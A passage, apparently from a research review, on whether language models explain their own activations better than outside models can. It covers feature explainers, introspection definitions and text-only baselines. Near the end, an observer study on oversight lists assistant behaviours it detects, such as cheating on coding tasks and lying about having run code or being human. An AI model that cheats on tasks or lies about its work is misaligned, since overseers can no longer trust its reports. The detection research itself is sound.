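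Qwen's 0.1% is hard to interpret because both measures depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its information. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and Llama represents Tokyo as (3, 4) and Paris as (4, 3). A second model stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, with Tokyo at (−4, 3) and Paris at (−3, 4). Within each model, the dot product of Tokyo and Paris is 24, so the two cities are equally similar in both. But the dot product of Llama's Tokyo vector and the second model's Tokyo vector is zero. Qwen could therefore represent cities much as Llama does and still score close to zero.

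A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, uses a measure that avoids this problem to compare small Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. It is called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations on the same inputs, one input per row, with each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

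where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA compares which inputs each model treats as alike, so the rotated model in the example would score 1. It also works when the two models' activations differ in length. Li and colleagues' table has no such measure, so it can't show whether Qwen's representations are really different or only arranged differently. Barez and colleagues find that separately trained models often develop similar features and algorithms, but that the evidence for matching representations is weaker and depends on fragile measures.

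The coordinates also help explain Llama-3-8B's tie. Two networks that start from different random weights wouldn't be expected to end up with the same coordinates, so the two Llama models' dot-product similarity of 96.6% suggests that they share a starting point. If so, Llama-3-8B is more like an earlier version of the target than an unrelated model, and its success doesn't show that an unrelated model could do as well.

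### Aligning the 70B model with the target

A better test is to change the alignment and keep the explainer the same. Li and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B and its projection. In one run, the projection started out random. In the other, they first ran both models on ordinary web text and fitted the projection for each layer to minimise

$$\lVert h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}\rVert_2 .$$

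The fitted projection should map the target's activation on "Tokyo" to something close to the 70B model's own activation on "Tokyo". Both runs then trained on the same labelled features.

| Test | Random projection | Aligned projection | Self-explainer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, judge | 63.9 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 83% |
| Features, simulator | 39.5 | 45.2 | 45.1 | all |
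| Full activations | 12.6 | 33.8 | 49.7 | 57% |
| Activation differences | 12.2 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 42% |

The model, the tokenizer, the labels and the training method were the same in both runs, so the improvement must come from the better projection. The random projection probably lost almost no information, since it maps 4,096 numbers to 8,192, but it put that information in a form the 70B model had never encountered.

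Alignment removed most or all of the self-explainer's lead on features, but a substantial lead remained on the other two kinds of vector. The remaining lead might be a further benefit of being the target, but it might also be due to imperfect alignment, since the dot-product similarity was only 21.5%. The formula pairs layers by number, although the target has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. If the researchers applied it literally, they matched the target's last layers to layers less than halfway through the larger model.

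Qwen never received an aligned projection. Its activations have the same number of dimensions as Llama's, so the researchers could have inserted Llama's vectors unchanged, but that might not have worked any better because the two models' coordinates are so different.

Qwen trails the self-explainer by 5.9 points under the judge's scoring, and the 70B model gained 10.2 points from an aligned projection. A little over half that gain would close Qwen's gap. Qwen might gain less, because full fine-tuning had already let it improve its projection more freely than the 70B model could with LoRA. But Qwen hasn't been trained with an aligned projection, so its deficit is only weak evidence that an unrelated model can't match the self-explainer on features.

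### Does the tokenizer matter?

If one tokenizer keeps "Tokyo" whole and another splits it into "Tok" and "yo", a feature that fires on "yo" would be easier to describe for a model whose own input contains that fragment. Such features are common enough to matter. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on SAE labels and used it on ordinary activations, it often named the current token instead of the broader topic. They attributed this to the many SAE features that represent particular tokens.

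There are also reasons to expect a shared tokenizer to have only a small effect. The feature's vector goes directly into the explainer, and the tokenizer processes only the question and the answer. And models that share a tokenizer can have different embeddings. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B split text into the same tokens, but their embedding vectors have different lengths.

The 70B model, unlike Qwen, shares the target's tokenizer, but with its random projection it trailed Qwen by 6.4 points with the judge and 8.5 on full activations. This suggests that sharing a tokenizer is not enough to make a good explainer, although the comparison isn't a clean test because the training methods differed.

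LoRA scored about the same as full fine-tuning when there was no projection to learn. The target's own copy scored 76.0 with LoRA and 76.2 with full fine-tuning, and on full activations the scores were 50.6 and 49.7. But the 70B model had a random projection matrix of about 33.6 million numbers. At rank 8, for example, LoRA would have trained fewer than 100,000 numbers to correct it. This limitation could easily have hidden some benefit from the shared tokenizer.

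The tokenizer may matter indirectly, by making it easier to align activations between models. Fitting a projection to pairs of activations requires knowing which token in one model corresponds to which token in the other. Within the Llama family, this correspondence is automatic. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers would have had to match tokens whose boundaries don't always coincide. They don't give this as their reason for aligning only the 70B model, but it would be a practical one. The tokenizer also affects the similarity measures, which compare activations at the same token position.

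None of these studies varied the tokenizer alone, because explainers from other model families also had different weights and training text. One way to isolate the tokenizer would be to give a copy of the target a new tokenizer, retrain only its embeddings and output layer, and then train it as an explainer. If this copy explained the target as well as the ordinary self-explainer does, the shared tokenizer would account for little of the self-explainer's advantage.

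### Outside explainers with more training

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives outside explainers a much better start. Its explainers answer questions about a text from a single activation, without seeing the text. An adapter turns the activation into several vectors and places them before the question. Training has two stages:

1. With the explainer frozen, the adapter learns from 469,000 examples to produce vectors from which the explainer can reconstruct the original text.
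2. The adapter and a LoRA addition to the explainer then train together on 950,000 question-answer pairs, such as what a person's profession was or what a text is about.

The first stage works across tokenizers because it reconstructs text instead of matching activations token by token. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference, and BERTScore measures how close the two are in meaning. The overall scores below are with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target.

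| Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (self-explainer) | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

The Qwen model of the same size came very close to the self-explainer, which the 14B model beat. The researchers compared self-explainers with Qwen3-4B for several targets and called the results "largely comparable". Llama's small lead over Qwen3-4B came from factual questions, where it scored 0.295 on ROUGE-L and Qwen3-4B scored 0.265. Qwen3-4B was level or slightly ahead on classification and gist summaries. This would make sense if an imperfect adapter conveys a text's topic but loses some details.

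The near-tie is also evidence against a large tokenizer effect, unless Qwen's greater skill made up for one. However, the study didn't control for the tokenizer. It used Qwen's tokenizer to limit every text to 64 tokens, which only determines how much text each model receives. Recovering a text's content is also a different task from describing a feature, and an outside model might match the model itself on one but not the other.

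A second experiment separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to explain Llama's activations, then froze the LoRA addition and trained only a new adapter for Qwen's own activations. Qwen then explained itself just as well as it did with a LoRA addition trained on its own activations from the start, scoring 0.260 compared with 0.254 on ROUGE-L and 0.347 compared with 0.344 on BERTScore. The reverse transfer was less successful. When Qwen explained Llama's activations with a LoRA addition trained on its own, its ROUGE-L score fell from 0.274 to 0.257 and its BERTScore from 0.369 to 0.346.

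Other results favour starting the explainer from a copy of the target model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained models on a variety of tasks to answer questions about their own activations. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually start such explainers, including the earlier LatentQA, from a copy of the target, and this usually works better than starting from another model. Millicent Li and colleagues used one model to explain another, with LatentQA-style explainers and with Patchscopes, for which they trained a linear map with an added constant. The explanations were generally worse than those from the same model, and the scores were inconsistent.

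The difference may come from how thoroughly each study trained the outside model to read the target's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used a large adapter and hundreds of thousands of alignment examples, and removing the alignment stage lowered scores. But the studies also differ in their tasks and models, so this is only a likely explanation.

An oracle that starts from the target model can also fail. In the forum post *activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe*, oracles started from small models with a trained quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and rarely identified the quirk.

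### Keeping the explainer identical to the target

Fine-tuning makes a self-explainer slightly different from its target. If being exactly the same model helps, a frozen explainer with a trained adapter should have an advantage. Pepper and colleagues argue that freezing the model best preserves whatever privileged access it has.

The researchers compared their adapters with activation oracles trained on the same data using rank-4 LoRA. On Wikipedia topics, the frozen model's description led to the right topic 82.9% of the time, against 81.6% for the oracle. On SAE features, 59.2% of the texts written from the frozen model's descriptions activated the feature, against 62.3% for the oracle. Keeping the model frozen, and so identical to the target, therefore brought no clear benefit in accuracy.

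The adapters also show how much a model gains from receiving vectors in its own coordinates. Pepper and colleagues trained several kinds on Llama's features and measured the loss on features held out of training, where lower is better:

| What the adapter does to the vector | Trained numbers | Loss on held-out features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.83 |
| Rescales it and adds a constant vector | 4,097 | 1.79 |
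| The same, plus a rank-4 map | 37,000 | 1.69 |
| Rank-4 map and constant vector only | 37,000 | 2.00 |
| Rescales it, adds a constant vector and a rank-256 map | 2.1 million | 1.62 |
| Rank-256 map and constant vector only | 2.1 million | 1.64 |
| Unrestricted map and constant vector | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

Rescaling a vector and adding a constant can't rotate it, so the second adapter works only if the model can already read the vector's direction. A model with unrelated coordinates would need a map to convert them. Including the original vector lowered the loss by 0.31 with a rank-4 map, which lets through only four directions, but changed it by only 0.02 with a rank-256 map. So Llama could learn a conversion from labelled features alone and do almost as well as when it received the vector directly.

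The unrestricted map overfitted, with a loss of only 0.64 on its training features. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to the wide spread of SAE features, which point in nearly all of the 4,096 available directions and so give a large map many chances to memorise. Each of Qwen's projections was also an unrestricted map, so part of Qwen's deficit may come from the type of projection.

Using a separate projection for each layer may also have hurt Qwen's performance. For Llama's own features, Pepper and colleagues found that a single adapter for all 32 layers did slightly better than 32 separate ones, with 65.7% of generated texts activating the feature, compared with 64.7% for the separate adapters. If Llama's layers have that much in common, one shared projection might have worked for Qwen too, and it would have had 31 times as many examples to learn from as each separate projection did.

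Pepper and colleagues never gave the same vectors to a different frozen model, so their results don't measure a self-advantage. Their closest comparison is with linear probes, which are simple learned maps. Llama completes "The author of the novel *The Republic* was born in the city of" with "Athens", and it may represent Plato along the way without naming him. When the frozen Llama received its own activations through an adapter, it named the unstated intermediate entity at some layer and token in 91.0% of 500 such prompts. Probes that mapped the activations into the space of a separate text-embedding model identified it in 85.6%. The probes' task was easier because they only had to choose from a fixed list, but their results show that an outside model's representations can capture much of what Llama can identify from its own activations.

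### Is reading one's own vectors introspection?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that even a real self-advantage wouldn't establish introspection in a strong sense. A language model computes everything from its hidden states, including whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. On this view, a self-explainer that turns a vector into "city names" is also doing ordinary processing, and it does well because the vector came from the same residual stream that now receives it.

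Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel would require the model to represent something about its own representations. They compare this to a reflective computer program, which can use the values in its memory and also obtain a description of them. Accurate reports can't prove that a model does this, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows too large could be reliable without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

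If their objection is right about features, another model with compatible weights should explain the target's features as well as the target does. Llama-3-8B does, and the 70B model comes close after alignment. Matching dimensions aren't enough, though. Qwen has the same activation length and number of attention heads as Llama, but it still needs to learn Llama's coordinates. Activation patching needs a different explanation, because the self-explainer led there even without receiving a vector. Self-simulation would explain that result, though Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel don't count it as introspection either.

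In an essay, Belinda Li interprets the same facts differently. Li places explainers on a scale from "extrospective" to "introspective" and holds that an explainer that shares the target's architecture or starting weights already has some privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel would regard the reuse of existing representations as ordinary processing, but Li thinks this reuse is what lets a self-explainer learn from fewer labels.

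That benefit is smaller when researchers can align an outside explainer using unlabelled text, and self-explanation doesn't always save computation. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, training a 12-billion-parameter model to explain itself took 33.6 GPU-hours for one pass through both stages' data, compared with 14.3 for a 4-billion-parameter outside model. Their validation losses differed by only 0.059. For a very large target, a small outside explainer could be the better choice even if slightly less accurate.

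Li's position also weakens the meaning of "privileged". Her definition requires a model to explain itself better than another model with equal resources can explain it, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't explain its own features better than Llama-3-8B did. If access comes in degrees, the two models have about the same access to Llama-3.1-8B's features, so that access belongs to a family of related models and not to the target alone.

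Li leaves open whether a model that explains itself builds a coherent representation of itself or uses general "translation" functions that turn internal states into words. The second possibility better fits Llama-3-8B's tie and Qwen's success at explaining itself using what it had learned from Llama's activations.

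## Could an outsider do as well from the text alone?

An outsider can often do as well, at least when the model hasn't been trained to explain itself. In several studies, either such models' reports about their internal states followed cues in the text, or an outsider that never saw those states did just as well. There have been fewer such tests of models fine-tuned as explainers, and the results are mixed.

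Song, Lederman and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate the problem. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. A language model can likewise get an answer right by using text that others could read too. Belinda Li's essay gives the example of asking a model which words matter most when it completes "Paris is the capital of". The model can name "Paris" and "capital" without examining itself, because the answer is obvious from the sentence.

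### What the outsider is allowed to do

The thermometer example is a reply to the "lightweight" definition of introspection that Comşa and Shanahan proposed in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Under this definition, a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and that state helped cause the description. The person with the thermometer would count as introspecting, since the fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report.

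Three stricter definitions lead to different conclusions about the hint experiment. Suppose Qwen answers B with a hint in the prompt and C without it, and the self-explainer correctly predicts that removing the hint changes the answer to C.

Song, Lederman and colleagues require a process that is more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of compute or less. The self-explainer fails this standard because a third party could delete the hint and run Qwen again. That takes about as much compute as asking the self-explainer and gives the right answer every time, while the self-explainer was right in 83.4% of cases.

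Belinda Li's definition gives the second model equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Li says that without this access, a model could win merely by simulating itself and observing the result. If the second model may run Qwen, the self-explainer fails again. If it may only learn from recorded examples, as Llama did, Qwen's 25.3-point lead counts as privileged access. Li describes the team's own results as privileged access, which fits the second reading better.

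In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel require the report to depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. They also require a representation of those states. The prediction could meet the first condition, because the question and hint don't reveal what Qwen would otherwise choose. It doesn't establish the second, because Qwen could have simulated both answers. They would look for further evidence, such as the model using the same internal signal to hedge its answer.

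Most of the disagreement over the first two definitions is about whether the outsider can run the target. The tests below mostly use a weaker outsider that can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strict privileged access as a model's access to a quantity that an observer can't reliably recover from the model's input and output texts.

### Reports that follow the style of the text

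Comşa and Shanahan's example was sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. They had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues suspected that models were judging how creative the sentence was instead.

To test this, they asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), at temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often when the subject was fictional.

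In a second test, the models judged whether sentences that they or the other models had written were generated at a clearly low or high temperature. The model that wrote a sentence did no better than the others, but no model did better than chance, so this test doesn't show that an outsider can infer temperature from the text. The first test is more informative because it shows what the models' reports depended on.

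Temperature is also hard for a model to detect. The sampling step applies it after the last layer has finished, so the activations behind a token don't contain the temperature used to choose that token. A model might still detect that it had written words to which it assigned low probability, and another model would be less able to judge that. These models showed no sign of using this clue.

### Right about grammar, without consulting its own probabilities

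A model's probabilities are internal to it, but researchers can measure them directly. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald compared the probabilities of 21 open models with the models' answers to questions about grammar. The models had 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and no extra training for the task.

Take the sentences "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model's direct preference for the first is

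$$D = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2),$$

where $P$ is the probability it gives to each sentence. The researchers also asked which sentence was better English, and measured the reported preference $M$ from the probabilities of the two possible answers. If model A consults its own probabilities, its $M$ should follow its own $D$ more closely than it follows the $D$ of a very similar model B.

The models usually preferred the correct sentence on both measures. But on 294 pairs where the models didn't all agree, the correlation between $M$ and $D$ never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The models could apparently answer from general knowledge of English, which other models also have.

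A slightly higher correlation within one model wouldn't prove self-access either, because every model resembles itself most. The researchers therefore used a regression that, in simplified form, is

$$r(M_A, D_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, r(D_A, D_B) + \beta_2 \cdot [A = B].$$

$r$ is a correlation, and the last bracket is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make $\beta_2$ positive. But after the researchers accounted for similarity, the correlation was slightly lower than expected when A and B were the same model. A second experiment, on next-word prediction, also found no special effect of being the same model, even with nonsense sentences and random word lists that had no correct continuation.

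Some of the outsiders were OLMo models that differed from the target only in their random starting weights. The feature experiments lack this control. But the study can't show whether fine-tuning would teach a model to access its own probabilities.

### Labels made from activations can still be readable in the input

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tried to build a task around a model's own activations. They chose a direction in activation space and sorted sentences into two groups by how strongly each one activated that direction. They then put labelled sentences in the prompt and asked the model to label a new one. The models did well, which seemed to show that they could monitor their activations.

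The sentences described actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". One of the directions came from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to separate wrong actions from acceptable ones. A reader could therefore guess most of the labels by asking whether each action was wrong.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still found a direction in the activations, but one that no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 70B version dropped close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

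The shuffled labels might also be harder to learn, since a few hundred examples can't determine an arbitrary direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. So the researchers repeated the test with a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts and gave it enough examples. Its accuracy fell in the same way. This removes the evidence that the models had access to their activations, though it doesn't prove that they had none.

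Ji-An and colleagues also used the directions along which activations vary most, which they found without moral labels. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained classifiers to predict the labels for these directions from the token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed the text. With comparable numbers of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the models.

They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which measured how strongly a model held a true belief and a false claim from its prompt. For instance, the prompt might offer evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels each belief's strength fell into. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well:

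| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true belief | Llama 3 70B, false claim | Gemma 3 27B, true belief | Gemma 3 27B, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

This comparison was uneven because the models had 30 examples and the classifiers could have up to 450. It shows that the two names contain enough information for this level of accuracy, but not that an outsider would learn from as few examples as the model did.

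Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The models didn't know that the score came from a probe on their activations. Since the words never changed, a model could raise the score only by changing how it represented them. Four open models showed small effects that weren't consistent across datasets. But this task requires a model to control its activations, and a model might be able to report a state that it can't control.

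### Descriptions that draw on the explainer's own knowledge

The text alone can also be enough to answer a question when an explainer receives real activations. Millicent Li and colleagues tested this with questions such as what currency a country uses. The target model read a text that mentioned the country, and an explainer answered the question from the target's activations. In the main test, the explainer and the target were copies of the same model. The researchers compared the explainer with another copy that received the original text but no activations.

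| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned explainer with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, untrained, with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Same model with text only | 64% | 68% |

These are average accuracies over six kinds of question. The activations gave the fine-tuned explainer no overall advantage. The explainer could have recovered the country's name from the activations and then answered from its own knowledge, without learning what the target knew.

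To test this, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy was right about currencies 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned explainer. It did about as well or better on most of the other questions, but worse on athletes' positions (58% compared with 66%). *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) names this kind of text inversion as a reason such explainers are hard to evaluate.

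The most useful test gives the target and explainer different knowledge. Millicent Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. The fine-tuned explainer identified the people's countries 72% of the time when their attributes fitted stereotypes about their names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among them. With entirely invented names and attributes, the explainer scored zero on every question, even though the target had learned the answers.

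The explainer may have scored zero because the facts weren't easily readable from the target's activations. In a related test, a linear probe on those activations identified only 18% to 38% of the attributes, even with at most ten options for each.

The reverse test avoids this problem. The researchers taught the invented facts to the explainer and used a target that had never seen them. An explainer that reported only the target's knowledge should have been unable to answer. The fine-tuned explainer still gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Guessing among a few options might account for the lower scores, but it is a less convincing explanation for 45%.

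This is a particular problem for matched comparisons because the self-explainer shares the target's knowledge. If both explainers answered from their own knowledge, the self-explainer would match the target more often and so would seem better at reading the target's activations.

Feature descriptions are harder to guess from the text alone, because the visible prompt contains little beyond the layer number. The explainer can learn which labels are common, but it can't work out from the prompt that one feature stands for city names and another for comparisons.

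### When the same questions are hard for every model

Models trained on similar text tend to get the same questions right, so an outside model can seem to have more information about another model than it does. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One classifier used that model's own activations on the question. Others used a different model's activations, which gave them information about the question but none from inside the target model.

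On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's. On questions where the two models differed, the target's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

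*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested fine-tuned language models instead of classifiers. It reports that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at judging whether Llama's answers were correct when both models saw the question and the answer. When they saw only the question, neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own correctness. Qwen may have done better in the first case because it knew more of the answers. The second result is harder to explain by a difference in skill, but the test didn't focus on questions where the models disagreed, so it could have missed a small advantage.

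### Fine-tuning can teach access, or a shortcut

The temperature and grammar studies used models with no fine-tuning for the task. So did Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's tests, although they included examples in the prompt. These results are good evidence against trusting an ordinary model's account of itself, but weaker evidence about fine-tuned explainers, because fine-tuning can create an ability that the original model lacked.

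*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models could report changes to their activations or other internal components. Their overall score for telling altered runs from unaltered ones was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the alterations used directions absent from its training. In some tests the question came before the model had written anything, so there was no output to read for clues.

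A model that reports tampering may be reacting to anything unusual, not specifically to tampering. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a condition in which they prompted the model to obsess over a concept but did not alter its activations. Untrained Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) used a different method to prevent fine-tuned models from getting the answer from text. They trained GPT-4o to choose between products for 100 imaginary people, using random weights for attributes such as price or size. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel write that the model's reports of its weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary GPT-4o, which could only guess from common sense.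 Further training on accurate reports raised the trained model's correlation to 0.74 on new kinds of choice. An outsider could still estimate the weights by watching enough choices, so the result meets a standard based on the text of a single conversation, but not Song, Lederman and colleagues' standard.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model to use cues in the text. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models to report the activation of a particular neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely followed the neuron's natural values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the value while the model was running, reports on neurons in later layers mostly did not follow the change, except near the end of the text. The models had learned to predict the value from the text without reading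 the neuron.

Their solution was to include such replacements in training:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}.$$

The first term penalises errors on natural values, and the second penalises errors on random values that the researchers inserted. The third discourages changes to the model's ordinary predictions. The model can't infer a random value from the text, so it can reduce the second term only by using the neuron itself.

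This made reports follow inserted values much better without making them worse on natural ones. It helped most on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, where the cues learned from English were less useful. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers absent from training. Tang and colleagues trained no outside explainer, so they show how to make a model depend on its internal state but not whether it can explain that state better than other models can.

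### The baseline that a matched comparison needs

In activation patching, Li and colleagues trained a version without the activation only for the self-explainers. A matched comparison should include such a version of the outsider too, trained on the same number of examples with all the visible information. What that information is depends on the task:

| Task | Information for the text-only outsider |
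|---|---|
| Feature description | Layer number |
| Activation patching | Prompt, patched token, layer numbers and the target's normal answer |
| Input ablation | Question, hint and the target's answer with the hint |

The target's normal answer belongs in this list because anyone using the model can see it. In input ablation, the outsider already worked from text alone, but it didn't see the answer Qwen gave with the hint. Qwen's lead might shrink if the outsider saw that answer.

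The outsider should also be the strongest available. In *Masked by Consensus*, Gemma's activations were usually the best outside source, and a comparison with a weaker model could have suggested an advantage for the target that would have disappeared in a comparison with Gemma. Researchers should report results separately for cases where the target and outsider give different answers, since shared answers can hide a real advantage.

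For tasks that supply an activation, another check is to swap the activation while keeping the text fixed. In the patching task, the explainer could receive the same Paris prompt with an activation from Rome and again with one from Madrid. If the target's answer changes from Italy to Spain, the explainer's prediction should change too. A predictor that relies only on the text would give the same answer both times.

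## Why do some comparisons find no self-advantage?

Nobody has established why some comparisons find no self-advantage. In two studies, researchers trained models to predict whether editing a conversation would change the target's behaviour, and a different model trained on the same data did as well as the target. One study used the same pair of models in which Li and colleagues had found a self-advantage on hints. The most plausible reasons are that the other model could read the target's reply and that the replies were too long for the target to simulate, but no experiment has tested either.

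### Two tests in which the outsider did as well

The earlier null result comes from the same study as the positive results on short answers. Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would give in to pressure, for example by switching answers when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o did slightly better when trained to predict Llama, reaching 76.5%.

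A single pair of scores can't rule out a self-advantage for Llama, because GPT-4o may be better at this task, which could hide a small self-advantage. But hiding one of about 15 points, the size estimated earlier for short answers, would take a skill gap of about 17 points in GPT-4o's favor. Binder and colleagues also present the two scores as an example of the general result that models had no advantage in predicting their own responses to pressure.

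*Would this change your answer?* found the same on a much broader task. Its data come from a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies and then searches for the cause:

1. The researchers run the target on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 10 or 30 replies to each.
2. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies, picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that defines it.
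3. Opus edits the prompt to test possible causes. The target replies to each edited prompt 10 or 30 times, and a third model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model rates how well these experiments support Opus's explanation, and the researchers discard the weak cases.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain animation code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, apparently because it relied on the inputs' names instead of the arithmetic. When Opus renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies, but the names "upper" and "lower" still produced it 57% of the time. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference.

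The explainer judges claims about such edits. It receives the original prompt, one of the target's replies, a description of the behaviour, how often the behaviour normally occurs (87% of the time here) and the edit. It then answers yes or no to the claim that the edit would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear-cut, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Renaming the inputs changed it by 83 points, so the correct answer for that edit is yes.

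In the matched test, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both trained on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and both were trained again on the same number of claims about Llama. The test sets had 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. The model explaining itself didn't beat the other model trained on the same claims on either target.

This test could have been too small to detect a lead like Llama's 2.9 points in predicting whether removing a hint would change its answer, though it would almost certainly have detected one like Qwen's 16.5 points on the same question. If the explainers were right about 75% of the time, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and a gap would need to be about 3 points to be distinguishable from chance. The real uncertainty may differ, because both explainers judged the same claims and several claims can come from one investigation.

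### An observer that beat two outsiders

A third study, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), found a very large self-advantage. It adds an observer role to the conversation, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant, Qwen3.6-27B, with a LoRA added. It answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The study's main tests use conversations with the original Qwen, so the observer is a self-explainer in the usual sense.

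The researchers trained it on about 50,000 question-answer pairs. In half of them, it had to predict something about a reply the assistant had not yet written. The other half were about replies shaped by a hidden instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate. The researchers then fine-tuned two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data about Qwen.

The tests covered behaviours that the training didn't target, and the study scores them by AUROC. If $s_+$ is the explainer's score for a random case in which the behaviour occurred and $s_-$ its score for a random case in which it didn't, then

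$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

Suppose an explainer gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so an explainer isn't penalized for scoring every reply too high.

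The observer averaged 0.907, Inkling-Small 0.684 and Nemotron 0.647. The study's appendix breaks the outsiders' results down by test and learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). At their best learning rates, the scores were:

| Question about the assistant | Qwen observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would its verdict change if the user hadn't given an opinion? | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
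| Did it give an answer it didn't believe because the user's purpose was harmful? | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Is its next action a way of cheating on a coding task? | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| Did it lie about having run code or being human? | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Would an irrelevant bet shift its numerical estimate? | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Average | 0.907 | 0.663 | 0.647 |

Inkling-Small's best average is 0.663 here but 0.684 in the main text, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Inkling-Small beat the observer on one of the five questions.

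### Were the outsiders badly trained?

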